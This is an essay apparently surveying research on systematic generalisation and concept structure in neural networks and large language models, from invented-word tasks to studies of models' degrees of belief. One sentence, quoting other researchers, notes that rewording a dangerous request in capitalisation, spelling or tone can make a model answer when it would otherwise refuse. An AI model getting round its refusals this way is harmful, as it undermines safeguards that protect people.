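Outputs alone can't show which of two routes Claude 3.5 Haiku took from Dallas to Austin, but they can rule out some explanations. A list gives right answers only to questions it contains, so a system that correctly answers questions no realistic list could have contained (Blockhead's list is not realistic) must be doing something other than looking up answers. Outputs are also often the only evidence outsiders have, since several companies keep the weights of their best models private.

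Suitable questions are hard to find, because few combinations are certain to be new to a large language model. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network on data they control, or by using invented words.

### Invented words and coloured circles

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did both. In their task, invented words stand for rows of coloured circles. Some words name a colour. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three function words change or rearrange the meanings of the words around them:

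- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red.

Function words can also occur together, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. A fourth colour word, "zup", appears in the examples only by itself. If it means yellow, someone who has seen "dax fep" should be able to work out "zup fep".

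Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 exercises of this kind. Each exercise used a new, randomly generated language, so memorising earlier word meanings did not help, and the network could improve only by getting better at working out meanings from a few examples and combining them. Training on many small learning tasks like this is called meta-learning. During the test, Lake and Baroni kept the network's weights fixed and supplied the examples in the input.

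Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same 14 examples and ten new instructions. People's answers were exactly right 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network's 82.4 per cent. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, the figures were 72.5 and 77.8 per cent. This close match is limited evidence of the network's ability, because Lake and Baroni had trained it to make typical human mistakes at about the rate people made them. Better evidence is that their most systematic network got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success for a meta-trained network with new combinations of colours and animals.

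Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because an ordinary network with no added symbolic machinery had been as systematic as people. They also used a standard test in which a network sees one example of "jump" and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer failed on 99 per cent of these commands with ordinary training and on 0.2 per cent with meta-learning. However, the meta-trained network failed completely on a test with longer sequences of actions and on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their method does not automatically extend to forms of generalisation the network hasn't practised.

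### Rerunning the network

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on further instructions. They used a version that Lake and Baroni had trained without the human-like mistakes, so imitation of people can't explain its errors. They looked for failures within one language, between languages that differ only in what each word means, and between languages with different rules.

Within one language, they generated 100 instructions using Lake and Baroni's code and tested the network on each instruction under every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

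Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one failure closely. In the vocabulary above, the instruction is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", and the right answer is three yellow circles followed by red, yellow, red. The network gave the right answer for 46 per cent of the assignments. Shuffling the order of the examples, as Lake suggested, raised the figure to 64 per cent. If a second way of grouping the words also counts as correct, the figures are 70 per cent before shuffling and 86 per cent after.

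The network had succeeded on the very similar instruction "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". Goodale and Mascarenhas compare it to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but can't understand the sentence when the names are swapped. The comparison is a little unfair, because the right answer to the easier instruction is six yellow circles, so a network that put them in the wrong order would still get it right. The 25 instructions that failed under every assignment are stronger evidence.

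The network's accuracy on the same difficult instruction depended on which colour "zup" stood for, which should not matter between languages that differ only in their labels. It was right 62 per cent of the time when the held-out colour was green and 16 per cent of the time when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy for every colour, but yellow remained the worst at 41 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for red. This difference between colours bears most directly on the generality constraint, because the network could usually form a combination with one colour but usually failed to form the same combination with another.

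At the third level, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the rules. In the original training, every function word produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for "repeat three times", but not one for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". It also couldn't copy an answer from its input if the answer came from a rule outside this range. Another network, trained without any rules that produced four circles, could not reliably learn "repeat four times", although its training included rules for three and five.

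Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give the new instructions to people. Since Lake and Baroni's participants made mistakes about a fifth of the time, people would probably fail on some of the harder ones. But it is hard to believe that anyone who could learn "three times" and "five times" couldn't learn "four times".

These failures come from a tiny network with a vocabulary of invented words, so they are weak evidence about large language models. Goodale and Mascarenhas nonetheless conclude that current networks with generic architectures do not behave systematically. For large models, they cite Lake and Baroni's supplementary material, in which GPT-4 scored 58 per cent on the task. That result dates from 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4.

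### Whether training explains systematicity

Goodale and Mascarenhas mainly argue that even if the network had behaved perfectly, Lake and Baroni would still have to explain why it did. The same type of network fails almost completely on the "jump" test after ordinary training, so its architecture does not rule out a "punctate" mind, one that can form a combination but not its rearrangement.

One reply, made in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024), is that networks used to do badly on tests of systematicity because their training gave them no reason to combine known parts in new ways and no practice at doing so. Meta-learning provides both. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also improve these skills through experience, but concede that no child learns by working through thousands of artificial grammars.

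An account based on training does explain systematicity, but it explains less than Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. Suppose everyone in a town can swim because the schools teach it. The lessons explain why everyone can swim, but someone who missed them might not be able to. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a punctate mind was impossible, or nearly so, and the training account doesn't imply this. If systematicity is only a very common feature of minds that have had the right experience, the account may be all we need. Evidence that people and animals recombine their concepts imperfectly favours this weaker view of systematicity.

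*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) proposes that one systematic network would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, but that a learning method that reliably produced such networks would be a much more serious challenge. The paper finds that Lake and Baroni's method does not meet this standard because the trained network still fails on several examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas's results support the same conclusion.

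Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, defend learned networks more broadly. Following the vision scientist David Marr, they distinguish the problem a system solves from the process by which it solves it. In their view, symbolic rules describe the problem, while networks increasingly describe the process in human minds. They point out that networks have become systematic only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, such as language, code and mathematics, so the rules still help explain why the networks are systematic.

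Goodale and Mascarenhas could accept part of this, because Fodor and Pylyshyn advised connectionists to study how brains implement symbolic systems. The remaining disagreement is over whether the process itself uses symbols or only approximates a task that symbols describe well. Griffiths and colleagues agree that settling this will require looking inside networks as well as designing better behavioural tests.

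Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, identified the circuit that a small transformer used to work out rules from examples. They confirmed the circuit's role by disabling parts of it, and described its operation in a form resembling a computer program. They could then edit the network's activations and predict how its behaviour would change. Fodor and Pylyshyn might call this circuit an implementation of a symbolic system, but the network acquired it through training, without anyone having to design it.

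### How varied the training data must be

If training explains systematicity, it should be possible to find out which training data produce it. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, studied this with commands such as "run twice and jump", which a network had to translate into the actions RUN RUN JUMP. In training, one of the eight verbs, say "jump", never appeared before the word "and". In the test it always did. (Commands joined by "after" had the opposite arrangement.)

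Wold and colleagues then varied how evenly the verbs occurred after "and" in the training data. They measured this by entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of commands in which the verb v comes second. If "jump" always comes second, H is 0. If all eight verbs come second equally often, H reaches its maximum of 3. When H is low, a network has little reason to separate the meaning of "jump" from the position in which it appears.

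Accuracy rose with entropy in all three ordinary types of network tested. At an entropy of 2, the transformer was close to 100 per cent accurate when all eight verbs sometimes came second, even though "jump" came second about 63 per cent of the time. At the same entropy, it was about 80 per cent accurate when only four verbs ever came second. All three types did poorly at an entropy of 1. Giving the transformer 6,000 different examples instead of 3,000 made little difference, and larger networks did no better. A network designed to treat all verbs alike succeeded even at an entropy of 0, so the task was always solvable.

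These results strengthen the case that training can explain systematicity. They also suggest that a network needs training data in which both subject and predicate vary a good deal, as they do in Evans's two series of thoughts, before it learns to use the parts separately.

The networks had fewer than five million parameters, and Wold and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other kinds of systematic generalisation. Researchers can also rarely measure this kind of entropy in a large model's training text. Still, a similar effect might explain why, in Balesni and colleagues' experiments, Llama could sometimes combine facts through Scala but not through Hay, whom the training documents mentioned in only a few roles. If so, large models may have reusable concepts only of much-discussed things, even if they store many facts about those things separately.

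### Unfamiliar combinations and swapped roles in large models

Large models combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways much more freely than the small networks do. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a model writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They also report that about 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. A new structure is weaker evidence than the poem, because a model can produce a grammatical sentence without representing what would make it true.

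Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that large models still perform unevenly. Changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request can lead a model to answer it when it would otherwise refuse, and common patterns in its training data can distort its reasoning. People have some of the same weaknesses. Like models, they judge the logic of an argument less well when its conclusion conflicts with general knowledge about the world.

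Swapped roles allow a stricter test, because a model that simply added together vectors for the words would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" in exactly the same way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a proposal that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, had made in 1990. It represents a sentence as

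E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is a vector for a word, such as "cats", and rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as subject. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of one vector is multiplied by each entry of the other, which gives a different result for cats as subject and cats as object. W and b convert the total into a vector of the right size.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of seven large language models, then replaced the models' own vectors with those from the equation. The models' behaviour stayed largely the same. In their most extensive analysis, they tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

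Researchers have also moved a word from one role to another inside a model. After they changed the role of "clever" in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The doctor and the lawyer can sensibly exchange roles, unlike the people and countries in Feng and Steinhardt's texts, so the model had to represent whether "clever" described the doctor or the lawyer.

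In another test, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to sentences that included the word "scientist", but never as the subject. The equation still worked when "scientist" was the subject. The language models' training data certainly included such sentences, so the combination was not new to the models. But the result shows that a model's state for a scientist as subject can be predicted from its states for scientists in other roles and for other subjects. We would not expect this if the model had a separate, unrelated entry for each pairing of a word and a role.

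McCoy and colleagues' results are some of the best evidence that large models have concept-level structure. They also affect the dispute about training. As Goodale and Mascarenhas point out, Smolensky agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity, but these results suggest that ordinary training can find something close to Smolensky's solution by itself.

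### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

All these tests concern the contents a system can represent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead use a model's outputs to study its attitude towards a content. They ask whether a single degree of belief can explain the model's answers to many different prompts about one uncertain event.

The tests covered three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, a model saw a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rougher estimate, and 13 asked for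 a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at certain odds.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model says yes to decision j is given by

logit Pr(yes to j) = aⱼ + bⱼ logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and bⱼ is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The numbers aⱼ and bⱼ may differ between decisions but are the same for every case in a domain. For a given decision, one patient can therefore differ from another only in z. After estimating aⱼ and bⱼ from some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder took a new case, inferred z from some of the model's answers, and predicted the others.

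The predictions worked well for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder measured them by concordance, the probability that a prediction ranks two cases in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing. Concordance for these models was between 0.8 and 0.95. Predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder had estimated the relation between belief and decisions from other domains or from differently worded decisions. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

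Weaker models were less coherent. For example, they often needed a higher degree of belief to take an action described as a bet than to take an equivalent action described differently. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

On an interpretationist account, such results are direct evidence of belief, because attributing a degree of belief lets an observer predict what the model will do. They also partly meet Stich's standard, since the same state seems to guide many decisions. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to settle whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state.

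Their results do not show that the contents of these beliefs have parts. A simple medical calculator could turn a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk score, then compare the score with a different threshold for each of the 13 decisions. The score would predict all the calculator's decisions, yet the calculator has no concept of a kidney that it could use in another thought. The 16 prompts about a patient all concern the same proposition, so they test how many ways the model can use one belief rather than whether it can form related ones.

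The game of Werewolf would be a good setting for testing both. Researchers could swap the accuser and the accused in a transcript and see whether the model's degree of belief about each player changed accordingly. They could also ask about every player in turn. Since only one is the werewolf, the degrees of belief should add up to 1, which a separate calculator for each player would not guarantee.

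Some of these beliefs may belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so a model's weights don't fix its degree of belief.

### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

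Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers cannot identify a model's attitudes without studying its behaviour in many contexts. Their main example is the difference between belief and what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. An engineer may accept that a bridge will be fully loaded every day, and design it accordingly, while believing that it won't be. A truth probe might give the same reading for both states.

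Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on the stakes. They therefore recommend varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and earlier conversation, then observing what it does. They borrow an illustration from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

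Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly meets this demand. They varied how bad mistakes would be, so that a model should act once the probability reached 33 per cent in some prompts and only 5 per cent in others. In the strongest models, a single degree of belief explained decisions well across this range. This favours belief over acceptance, although the stakes existed only in the prompt. The evidence on the other criterion is less clear, because the models' degrees of belief also changed when the models reasoned differently about the same information.

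Friedman and Duede are right that most probing experiments can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but probes could still help. A researcher could apply the same probe to a statement while changing the stakes, and check whether the probe's reading stayed the same. Friedman and Duede consider designing suitable data for this a research task of its own, and they don't propose abandoning work on models' internal states.

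Behaviour can only partly test the generality constraint. It shows which combinations a model can handle, and researchers need it to check the effect of an intervention such as moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer. But it can't show whether the model uses the same state for Paris in every thought about Paris. For predicting what a model will do or deciding whether to trust it, this may matter less than how the model performs on severe tests. Friedman and Duede call a test severe if a system without the relevant ability would almost certainly fail it. In a severe test of recombination, a model that relied on memory and association would give wrong answers. For example, a researcher could reverse the rules of rock, paper, scissors in a prompt and then ask, in varied wording, who wins each round.
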